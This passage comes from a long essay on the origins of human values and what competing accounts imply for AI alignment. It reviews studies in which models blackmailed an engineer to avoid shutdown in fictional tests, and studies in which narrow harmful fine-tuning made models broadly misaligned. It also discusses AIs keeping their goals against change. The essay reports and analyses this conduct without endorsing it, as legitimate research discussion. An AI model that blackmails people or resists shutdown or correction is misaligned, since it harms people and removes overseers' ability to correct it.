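where $y_w$ is the better answer, $y_l$ is the worse one, $\pi_\theta$ gives their probabilities under the model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives their probabilities before this stage, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a fixed setting. Only differences between the two answers can affect the result. If both support immigration but one has clearer paragraphs, the model learns to write clearer paragraphs.

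To test this explanation, the researchers made 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When they marked the supportive answers as better, DPO raised the model's probability of supporting immigration by 0.53. When they marked the opposing answers as better, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition, because fine-tuning had left it with little tendency to oppose. Another method, which penalises any move away from the fine-tuned model, had almost no effect in either direction. The effect of the same preferences therefore depended on the model's existing tendencies and on the learning rule, as shard theory would also predict for people.

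### Teaching the reasons

In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers tried to stop this.

Researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of the assistant declining to misbehave in situations very similar to those in three tests of misconduct. This reduced the average rate of misconduct on the tests only from 22% to 15%. They then prompted the model that wrote the examples to think about its ethics, and trained on the resulting answers. The assistant behaved equally well in the new examples but explained its reasons more often. After this training, the rate of misconduct fell to about 3%.

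Another training set consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice in line with the constitution. The assistant never faced the dilemma itself and had no chance to blackmail anyone. Yet 3 million tokens of this advice improved the test results as much as about 85 million tokens of examples resembling the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment.

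This resembles the difference between the hiker's habit at the fork and her love of water. The model seems to have learned something that applied both to blackmail and to conversations about someone else's problem. If it had learned only to refuse a certain kind of offer in a certain kind of story, we would expect those conversations to teach it little about blackmail. But the answers with reasons may also have been better in other ways, so the result isn't a clean comparison of principles with habits. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution more closely, the rate of misconduct was 19%.

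Kutasov and colleagues also trained a pretrained model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, most of which were unrelated to blackmail. With enough of this text, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In separate runs with a smaller model, the improvement from constitutional documents lasted through further reinforcement learning. This training came after pretraining, so its effect counts against the strongest reading of Minder's result.

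Here a written specification comes first, and the model's conduct follows from it even in cases it doesn't mention, as a defender of the specification-first account would hope. But the model could use the documents only because it had already been trained on an enormous amount of text about honesty, loyalty and blackmail. The constitution did not have to supply those concepts, just as Abbeel and Ng's program did not have to discover which features of driving mattered.

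The model also had not fully adopted the character it had learned about. It answered differently when the researchers asked what Claude believes than when they asked what "you" believe. In another test, an earlier version of Claude behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The researchers infer that when the model's safety training doesn't clearly apply, it defaults to behaving as AIs usually do in fiction. Their evidence comes from one company's models and a few invented scenarios, and they say it cannot rule out misconduct in others.

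### How bad advice spreads

Training on a few examples can worsen a model's conduct in unrelated situations as well as improve it, as Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises their experiment. They fine-tuned models on programming answers that contained security flaws. The models went on to write insecure code, as expected, but they also became toxic in ordinary conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

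In the control experiments, models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the conversation presented as teaching material. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to cause the change. It seems to have mattered that the assistant was giving insecure code to someone who hadn't asked for it, and a model could generalise from that to an assistant that harms people.

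Later researchers produced the effect by training models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of one small model, one on each kind of advice, and asked each copy 168 questions from other areas. Between 27% and 35% of the answers were coherent but misaligned.

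One explanation is that a model has a general representation of good and bad conduct, and narrow training flips it. A supporter of the low-dimensional bottleneck argument relied on results like these. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the spread is less general than it looks. They recorded the internal activity that each of 822 questions produced in a model before the harmful training, and measured how far it was from the average activity for the training questions. Questions further from that average tended to get less evil answers after training. Over 12 combinations of model and training set, the rank correlation averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that the answers became less evil in exact order of distance.

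This gives shard theory a measure it lacked of how similar a new situation is to those that formed a learned influence. Li's distance comes from the model before training, and it could have failed to predict anything. However, in three of the four training sets, questions close to the training data were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for an evil answer. The scores also came from another language model, whose agreement with human raters was only moderate (a correlation of about 0.6).

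Misalignment depended on the form of the training material as well as its content. When Li and colleagues presented the same harmful material as code instead of advice, it caused an average of 52.5% less misalignment across the models and sets they tested. If a model had simply learned to "be bad", the form should not have made so much difference.

### What an internal direction can show

Much of the argument over a shared representation depends on "directions" inside a model. At each layer of the network, a piece of text produces a long list of numbers. Researchers take the average list for misaligned answers and subtract the average list for aligned ones:

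$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\bar h_i^{\,\text{mis}} - \bar h_i^{\,\text{al}}\right),$$

where $\bar h_i$ is the average activity over an answer to question $i$. The result is a direction from good answers towards bad ones. Its cosine similarity with another such direction is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Earlier work had compared models trained on different harmful sets and found similarities mostly above 0.8, as if every kind of bad training led to the same place.

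Li and colleagues confirmed this for similar training sets but not for different ones. In one model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77. The directions from bad medical advice and insecure code had an average similarity of −0.04, so they were essentially unrelated. The researchers then removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice. If both kinds of training had used one representation of badness, the model should have improved, but it became more misaligned.

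Haseeb and Tahir found more in common among their three misaligned models. They ranked attention heads, the components that move information from one part of a text to another, by how much each pushed a model in its misaligned direction. Three of the 368 candidates ranked in the top five for every model. Replacing the contributions of each model's top five heads with those of the original model reduced misalignment from 39% to 23% in the medical model, from 51% to 13% in the financial one and from 42% to 11% in the sports one. Replacing the contributions of random heads in the same layers reduced it much less.

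These results are compatible, because Haseeb and Tahir used only the three kinds of advice that Li's team also found to be alike and did not test insecure code. Their final comparison involved only nine questions, and a good deal of misalignment remained in the medical model. Together, the two studies suggest that a model reuses some mechanisms for similar lessons, but they do not suggest that a single mechanism controls good conduct.

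Even a perfectly general direction would not be enough to establish whether a model will act kindly or cruelly. Haseeb and Tahir point out that such a direction may also reflect differences in topic or style. And a model that predicts novels needs to distinguish cruel characters from kind ones, just as a novelist does, however the model itself behaves.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a direction in a model's internal activity that predicts which of two tasks the model will choose. Pushing the activity along this direction changes the choice. But the direction's response reverses when the model plays an evil character, so whatever the direction represents seems to depend on the character the model is playing.

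Pretraining also affects how far bad conduct spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) describes an artificial setting in which models that had seen more misaligned answers in pretraining showed more spread on the hardest task after narrow training, about 15% compared with 7%. The extra misaligned answers made little difference on the easiest task. Tice and colleagues report that their stories about good AIs did not protect models against emergent misalignment. Good conduct learned in pretraining can evidently last through ordinary later training and still be lost after a small amount of harmful training.

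### Coherent answers and weak incentives

None of these experiments shows whether a model's preferences are more than a tendency to give certain answers. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, approached this question by repeatedly asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes. If a single score for each outcome can predict the choices, the model answers as if it had a utility function. Larger models were more coherent in this sense. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), however, found that measurements of models' values were unstable, so some of the apparent values may come from the way researchers ask.

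Newer work supports the finding of coherence, at least for this type of question. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the test with seven recent models and four kinds of outcome, such as countries and policies. Scores fitted to some of each model's choices correctly predicted 94.4% of the rest on average, and 88.9% in the worst of the 28 cases. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models' choices between risky investments were almost perfectly transitive, meaning that a model that chose A over B and B over C also chose A over C.

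Both results can be right. The students who priced keyboards and trackballs ranked the products consistently, although an irrelevant number changed what they would pay. A model can likewise be consistent when asked one way and give different answers when asked another. Tice's team averaged over eight versions of each question, with the options in both orders, to reduce this problem.

Coherence is also weak evidence of where a preference came from or how deep-seated it is. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* fine-tuned a model to match preset levels of risk tolerance, and the model's later choices fitted those targets closely. The model thus acquired a coherent preference after the rest of its training, which fits poorly with the word "innate" in the paper's title.

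What a model does is a harder test of its values than what it says. A rat that wants the light will press a lever for it, and we might expect a model that wanted an outcome to work harder for it. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences to improve their performance on tasks and found no reliable effect. The paper also cites a 2026 study that found only moderate coherence between what models say they prefer and what they choose. People also fail to act on what they say they value, as the smoking brothers showed, but most would put extra effort into at least some of the things they claim to want.

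### Acquired preferences and inherent values

Heylighen concludes from his evolutionary account that AI systems have "acquired preferences" and not "inherent values". A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself, whereas a language model produces text for other people and would stop if the electricity failed. He thinks it takes its goals from its users and has no drive of its own, so he sees no reason to fear that it will want to dominate anyone.

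The word "acquired" is right, since researchers repeatedly changed models' conduct by changing what the models learned from. But something acquired can still be a value. On Rigoli's account, the light had become an end for the rats, although it meant nothing to them at first, and a person's love of wilderness or ambition to practise law is acquired too. Heylighen himself counts any systematic preference as a value, so his definition would include the preferences of models.

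His distinction must therefore depend on the word "inherent", in particular on whether a model cares about anything for its own sake. He says bodily needs give human values their persistence and force outside conversations with users. The evidence on force mostly supports him, because the models' stated preferences had so little effect as incentives. The evidence on persistence is mixed. When Minder and colleagues trained their models further on 60,000 chemistry examples, all of them followed the constitution less well, but those with early comments still followed it better than the others. Adding 3,000 of the old safety examples largely restored what the models had lost.

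Sotala's test counts a value as intrinsic if its appeal outlasts the original reward. The test can't distinguish a language model's intrinsic values from anything else it has learned, because developers usually freeze a model's weights after training. Everything the model has learned then outlasts the reward, including abilities that aren't values, such as spelling.

The weakest part of Heylighen's argument is his claim that nothing in the way people build AI would produce a desire for power or survival. Models learn from text written by people, who want these things, and from their stories about machines that want them. In the blackmail tests, Claude sometimes reasoned that if it were wiped it could no longer pursue the goal in its instructions. This reasoning requires no biological need to survive. Kutasov's team thinks Claude was continuing a dramatic story in a familiar way, but even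 if so, the blackmail would harm an engineer just as much.

Language models are a poor substitute for children. They have no bodies, so nothing in them corresponds to the lack of sodium that made the rats want salt. They have no innate drives, only a rule for learning from text and whatever rewards developers add, and these contain nothing like Byrnes's circuits for sympathy or approval. Children also experience simple pleasures before they learn abstract ideas, whereas words for both, such as "juice" and "honour", appear in the same month of a model's training, often on the same page. The best-controlled experiments also used small models, usually trained only once under each condition, and measured conduct by choices between written options.

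The most serious limit on what these experiments can tell us about the origin of human values is the text the models are trained on. It is full of praise, blame and argument about what people should want, so a model starts from values that the writers had already reached by climbing Alexander's ladder. The experiments can show how a learner takes up values that others have put into words, but not whether anyone could have arrived at those values from habits alone. Testing that would require a model trained on no text about what is good or bad, and excluding such text would leave hardly any human writing to train it on.

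## What each account implies for aligning AI

How an engineer tries to give an AI human values depends on where she thinks values come from. If she thinks they come from a specification, she will work on the AI's reward function. If she thinks they grow out of learned heuristics, she will plan its training much as parents plan a child's upbringing. If she thinks people learn them as concepts, she will ask people what they value. A team could do all three, but each approach can fail in a different way.

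### Designing the reward

Byrnes hopes to work out how the brain's social drives operate in enough detail that programmers could give an AI something similar. He has in mind future systems that plan and learn from reward the way he thinks the brain does. The best evidence for the plan is that something like it already works in people. By his rough estimate, 99% of people care about following and enforcing social norms for its own sake, which he attributes mostly to approval reward.

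An ordinary reward for good behaviour might not have the same effect. Suppose a programmer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want her to notice, which gives it no reason to follow the rules when she can't see it. A person with approval reward can be proud of keeping a rule when she is alone, because her brain also rewards the thought that her friends would approve if they knew.

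Byrnes also uses approval reward to explain why people disagree about how dangerous AI will be. He agrees with researchers who expect a capable AI to pursue its goals ruthlessly by default. Others find the idea bizarre because people don't usually behave that way. He thinks people take the effects of approval reward so much for granted that they expect them in any intelligent agent.

An AI that wants to cure cancer has a reason to keep that goal until the cure exists, because it might stop working on the cure if its goal changed. People are much more relaxed about their aims changing over the years. Byrnes explains this by arguing that people endorse roughly the desires that would impress their friends and idols, who may well admire someone for changing. Most people would also stop "helping" someone who hated the help, but an AI without approval reward would need some other reason to stop.

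He explains long-term plans in the same way. An 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class because she wants to be a doctor has never practised medicine, so past rewards for practising it can't be motivating her. Byrnes thinks she is usually acting on the pride she feels today. He also thinks courts and tax offices depend on approval reward, because they survive a few corrupt officials only if most of the others care about the rules. A society of AIs without approval reward would need rules that held even if every enforcer was looking for a profitable way to break them, and nobody has designed such rules.

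One reader objected that if approval reward can explain saving up for a car, it can explain almost anything, and asked what it predicts that other theories don't. Sociopaths should provide a test, because Byrnes thinks they have very little approval reward. But he could explain impulsive sociopaths by saying they lack the pride that sustains long plans, and sociopaths who scheme patiently for years by saying they lack the pride that restrains other people. The theory needs to predict one of these results and rule out the other.

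Byrnes himself strongly doubts that approval reward would make a very capable AI safe, though he has no proof that it wouldn't. Nobody knows how to program it, and the details of the human version are still unsettled. An AI would also not grow up in a human body, at human speed, among people. Even an exact copy of human drives might suit it badly, because the best reward function depends on the learner, as Singh and colleagues' definition makes explicit.

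A capable AI might also find ways to get approval that most people can't use, such as editing its own mind or fooling everyone around it for a long time. Another reader pointed out that approval matters only to someone who cares about the person giving it. People know that animals have preferences about food and territory but seldom let those preferences guide their own conduct, and an AI might come to treat human preferences the same way.

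Even if the drive worked as intended, the AI might satisfy it in ways the designer never wanted, as people did when they invented contraception. It might also confuse means with ends, as in Marklund and colleagues' toy world.

### Choosing the upbringing

If Pope and Turner are right, a trainer doesn't need a reward function that describes human values. Reward strengthens whatever led up to it, as it did for the baby with the juice. A trainer could therefore reward an AI for honest answers in many kinds of situations, at moments when it was considering whether its answer was true. The trainer would want to do this early, before the AI could plan to get the reward by other means. Once the AI cared about honesty, it would have a reason to avoid anything that might make it dishonest.

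Experiments with language models have produced mixed results on whether early lessons work better than late ones. Adding reasons to the examples made a clearer difference, so an engineer would probably gain more by improving the lessons than by changing when they are taught.

The main objection is that an AI might later change its early values by thinking about them. Suppose it has learned separately to be truthful and to keep users happy. In the process Ruthenis describes, it might look for a purpose that both habits serve, decide that this purpose was always to keep users content, and begin telling comforting lies. This could happen even if its training was sound and never rewarded a lie.

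Byrnes offers a reason to expect less change, at least in an AI without approval reward. Such an AI would judge any change to its values by the values it already has. Imagine that it has two aims and spends a share $p$ of its time on the first and the rest on the second, and that it scores the result as

$$U = \log p + \log(1-p).$$

An equal split scores about −1.39, while spending 90% of the time on one aim scores about −2.41. As the time for either aim approaches zero, the score falls without limit, so the AI would never choose to drop one. Byrnes only tentatively expects real systems to behave like this, and the result depends on the logarithms, which make each aim's first hours far more valuable than its later ones. If the score were $1.01p + (1-p)$, the AI would give up the second aim entirely.

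Stability would also preserve values instilled by mistake. If the trainers had accidentally rewarded flattery along with honesty, an AI that protected its early values would protect the flattery too. The plan works best if values stay open to correction until the trainers stop making mistakes and then become stable, but shard theory gives no way to time this.

### Learning values from choices

Millidge's view suggests taking values from the people who already have them. One way is to watch what people do. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the process begins with a list of value labels for some activity, such as driving. A program then learns what each label means in practice, as a score for each action, and how much each person cares about it. It represents what a person wants as a weighted sum,

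$$R(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, R_i(s,a),$$

where $R_i$ scores action $a$ in situation $s$ on value $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight she gives that value.

Suppose a motorway scores 0.9 for safety and 0.3 for low cost, while a back road scores 0.5 and 0.8. A driver who gives safety 70% of the weight rates the motorway at 0.72 and the back road at 0.59, so she takes the motorway. A driver who gives it 30% rates them at 0.48 and 0.71, so he takes the back road. The program can infer their weights from their choices. But if the safer road were always cheaper too, both drivers would take it, and the program couldn't use their choices to tell their weights apart. Such correlation made the weights harder to learn in one of the method's two simulated tests, which used a road network inspired by Shanghai's.

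A weighted sum is easy to inspect and allows for people who share values but rank them differently. However, the program can't discover a value that nobody listed. A driver may also care far more about speed when she is taking a child to hospital, and a single set of weights won't capture this unless the scores account for the emergency. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour is also an unreliable guide to what a person wants. Of the two brothers who wanted to stop smoking, the one who failed would appear not to value his health.

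### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, instead ask people what they value. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define a value as a criterion that someone uses to make choices and that is not merely a means to something else. A person choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a real conversation, but only the second criterion reflects what she cares about.

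To find these criteria, a chatbot interviews people about past choices and asks what they paid attention to. It then summarises the answers on a "values card". The cards distinguish values that share a name. One person who values honesty attends to the strength of the evidence for what she says, while another attends to whether the words feel true to herself.

The cards alone don't show which value an AI should follow when two apply. Klingefjord and colleagues therefore ask people whether someone who moved from one value to another, in a given context, would have become wiser. By "wiser" they mean that the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one, or balances it with something else that matters, so that the person no longer needs the old one in that context. If most people agree, an arrow joins the two cards. They call the whole network a moral graph.

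They rank the cards with PageRank, a method originally used for web pages, in which a vote counts for more if it comes from something that has itself received votes. In a simple version, the score of card $v$ is

$$S(v) = 0.15 + 0.85 \sum_{u \to v} \frac{S(u)}{n(u)},$$

where the sum covers every card $u$ with an arrow to $v$, and $n(u)$ is the number of arrows leaving $u$. Suppose people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A. B scores 0.15, A scores about 0.28 and D about 0.39. Another card that beat only an unranked rival would score 0.28, although it and D had each won one comparison.

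Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 people chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and politics. Participants considered how a chatbot should answer one of three questions, including one from a Christian girl thinking about an abortion. About 97% arrived at a values card, including some who had begun with a slogan. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and 89% of participants thought it was fair even if their own value had not come out on top. "Informed Autonomy", a value from women who had considered an abortion themselves, rose to the top under PageRank as more people took part, but slipped slightly when ranked by direct votes.

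This is encouraging evidence that people can agree on more than their slogans suggest, but it is weaker evidence that the winning values are wiser. A language model wrote the stories that participants judged, and it was told to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results. Since an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for a keyboard, a sympathetic story could well change which value they call wiser. Showing half of the participants a story in which the person's values change in the opposite direction would help measure this effect.

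They also report that people were as willing to apply cards from other questions (38.3% of the time) as cards from their own (38.2%). They take this as a sign that the values carry over to new situations. It could also mean that the cards were agreeable enough to suit almost any conversation, and the program had already picked cards similar to the participant's own.

Unlike the method that learns from choices, the moral graph would probably treat the two smoking brothers alike, since both would say they cared about their health. It also accounts for context directly. But it depends on what people say in a 15-minute session, and many participants said they left with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. They may have discovered values they already had or constructed new ones during the interview. The study covers how to collect and combine values, and leaves training a model on those values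 to later work.

### Who gets asked

Most published work on alignment is much less careful about where its values come from. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers and found that few define "values". They judged that 91% did not say whose values they meant, and classed 87% as using some form of utility maximization, in which a system tries to get the highest possible score on a single scale.

Smart and colleagues argue that this brings in a theory of human nature from economics without anyone defending it. The theory treats a person's values as individual, consistent and unchanging, whereas anthropologists find that values get much of their meaning from particular societies and situations. They also question what researchers learn from finding that language models' choices fit a utility function, since developers trained the models to maximize one. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't by itself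 explain why *Utility Engineering* found larger models more coherent.

Some of their other figures are less reliable. They report that 53% of the papers treat values as static, but their annotators agreed on that question only about half the time. An engineer can also use utility in training without believing that people maximise it, just as a doctor can summarise a patient's health in one number without believing that health is a number. The complaint is strongest where readers can't tell whose judgements went into the single score.

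Smart and colleagues also worry about what they call "alignment without humans", in which language models replace people as judges because people are slow and expensive. This has some appeal if values are learned concepts, since a model has learned those concepts from a great deal of human writing. But its judgements then reflect whoever wrote that text and whoever trained the model afterwards, and people who disagree have no obvious way to object. The moral graph avoids part of the problem because people do the voting, although a language model conducts the interviews and writes the stories. It is also clear whose values the graph represents, but they are only those of Americans.

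Smart and colleagues recommend studying values in the societies where people hold them. This would give engineers a much richer description of what people care about, but the engineers would still have to decide what an AI should do when two societies, or two neighbours, want incompatible things.

### Punishment and Yellowstone

An AI that knew everything about a person's values and their history could still have to choose between what the person now endorses and what those values once achieved. If people love wild places because their ancestors found food there, as Alexander suggests, the AI could protect those places or make sure everyone has enough to eat.

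In a dialogue on Slate Star Codex, Alexander shows how hard it is to choose consistently which heuristics to keep as values. Simplicio wants murderers to suffer even if this deters nobody. Sophisticus replies that he is clinging to an obsolete heuristic for keeping a community safe. Simplicio agrees, but says that wanting to preserve Yellowstone National Park is also an obsolete heuristic, for finding elk meat, and that surely Sophisticus doesn't want to pave the park over.

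Sophisticus says that Yellowstone gives him joy, whatever the source of that joy. Simplicio says that he takes joy in seeing murderers get what they deserve. Sophisticus objects that Simplicio's wish to see murderers punished conflicts with other values they share, because it aims to make people suffer. Simplicio accepts that those values might outweigh his wish, but points out that paving Yellowstone could bring jobs and cheaper housing, so preserving it also makes people less happy. Sophisticus answers that this isn't his aim. Simplicio asks why the aim should matter so much. Any principle Sophisticus gives, such as that causing harm is worse than allowing it, looks like another heuristic he has turned into a value.

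Many people would side with Sophisticus on both questions, wanting an AI to protect Yellowstone for its own sake but to punish criminals only as much as safety requires. The AI would then follow the endorsed value for Yellowstone and the original purpose for punishment, although both values have the same kind of history. Neither rule gives both answers, so these people must be relying on some further value, such as a dislike of suffering, for which Alexander also offers an evolutionary explanation.

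People may also have misunderstood what a value is for, which gives an AI a practical reason not to replace the value with its supposed purpose. Alexander describes patients who could not eat and lived on intravenous fluid meant to contain everything the body needs. Some developed a strange form of diabetes and died before doctors found that the fluid lacked chromium. Ordinary food had always supplied enough, so nobody had noticed that people needed it. An AI that replaced parks with whatever it thought parks were for could make a similar mistake. This is a reason for caution about changing values, but it applies as much to the desire for revenge as to the love of nature.

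### When people are wrong about their values

In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Dearnaley wants a definition of human values that also explains when people make mistakes about them. Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", is that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Dearnaley finds this too vague, because nobody knows whether extrapolating people's wishes this way would lead to one answer. He argues that evolutionary psychology, by contrast, can predict these mistakes, because evolved intuitions are likely to misfire in situations unlike those in which they evolved.

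His main example is sympathy for AI systems. Until recently, everything intelligent that people met was alive and had interests of its own, so people benefited from treating at least some intelligent creatures fairly. In his view, an AI is a tool, like a beaver's dam, and engineers can build it to want only what is good for people. He concludes that giving it moral weight would be a mistake, like walking towards a mirage to quench one's thirst. He thinks the mistake would be dangerous if it led people to give power to an AI that did not share their values. He would still give moral weight to a human mind copied onto a computer, because evolution shaped its wants.

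The walker who sees a mirage is making an error because he wants water and won't get any. Someone who cares about an AI may not be missing anything she wants. Dearnaley calls her sympathy maladaptive, meaning that it doesn't serve her evolutionary fitness, but using contraception doesn't either, and few people would call that a mistake about their values. His warning about danger is more persuasive because it appeals to something nearly everyone values now, humanity's survival, and it would be just as strong if sympathy had no evolutionary history.

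Dearnaley says he is offering practical advice and describing the judgments people tend to make, not claiming that anything is right or wrong in itself. An engineer can therefore use his theory to decide where to look for errors, but not to determine whether someone who knows where their sympathy came from, and still endorses it, is mistaken.

### If evolution shaped the judges

Realism about value is the view that some things are good whatever anyone thinks. If it is true, perhaps an AI should find out what those things are. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that realism fits badly with what we know about evolution.

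She starts from the claim that natural selection strongly influenced what people value, mostly by shaping simpler tendencies they share with other animals. If people had evolved like lions, for instance, men might often feel that the situation called for killing other men's children, and people's considered moral judgements would probably be very different too. A realist then has to explain how these influences relate to the truth about value.

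If evolution's influence on people's value judgements has no relation to which judgements are true, then evolution pushed them around the way wind and tide push a boat bound for Bermuda. A few might be true by luck, but most would probably be false. Careful thought would not correct them, because people can only test some value judgements against others, and evolution influenced all of them.

The realist can instead say that evolution favoured ancestors who could recognise what was truly good. Street thinks a better and simpler explanation is that the judgement that we should return a favour works like the reflex that pulls a hand from a hot surface, by linking a situation to a useful response. That judgement would have helped our ancestors survive and have children whether or not it was true, so its truth adds nothing to the explanation.

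A realist who replies that evolution led us to many true judgements because survival really is good is relying on one of the judgements in question. Pain looks like a harder case for Street, since it seems bad whatever anyone thinks of it. She imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a drug that makes him enjoy the sensation. He still has reason to let the leg heal, because he needs to walk, but the sensation no longer seems to give him one. If we insist that the sensation isn't pain unless he dislikes it, his dislike is part of what makes pain bad.

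Street thinks that what is valuable depends on what people value after they have weighed their judgements against one another. People can still be wrong. A man who thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment is mistaken if he would give up that belief after comparing it with everything else he values. Her conclusion depends on evolutionary claims that she calls speculative, but she adds that any good causal explanation of our values raises the same problem, including one based on childhood rewards or on culture.

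So even if the dispute about origins were settled, an engineer would still not know what the AI should do. If Street is right, a value's original purpose has no authority just because it came first, and the value a person endorses still has to survive comparison with their other values. If realism is right, a value's history may be a reason to doubt it, but the engineer still needs another way to find out what is good.

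The history of a value can still matter to the person who holds it. Someone who learns that a rule about sexual purity probably protected people from syphilis may decide that she only ever wanted to avoid disease, and drop the rule. Someone else may learn the same thing and keep the rule because it has become part of her religion. An AI could explain this history to both of them and help them think about it. That would respect their values more than deciding in advance what the rule was for.

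This works less well when people have to share one policy. The moral graph depends on finding a third value that both sides would call wiser, and it left out the roughly 4% of cases where none was found. A court has to decide on a sentence even in those cases. If Simplicio and Sophisticus had examined all their values and still disagreed, an AI advising the judge would need a fair way to choose between their views, which no account of where their values came from would provide.
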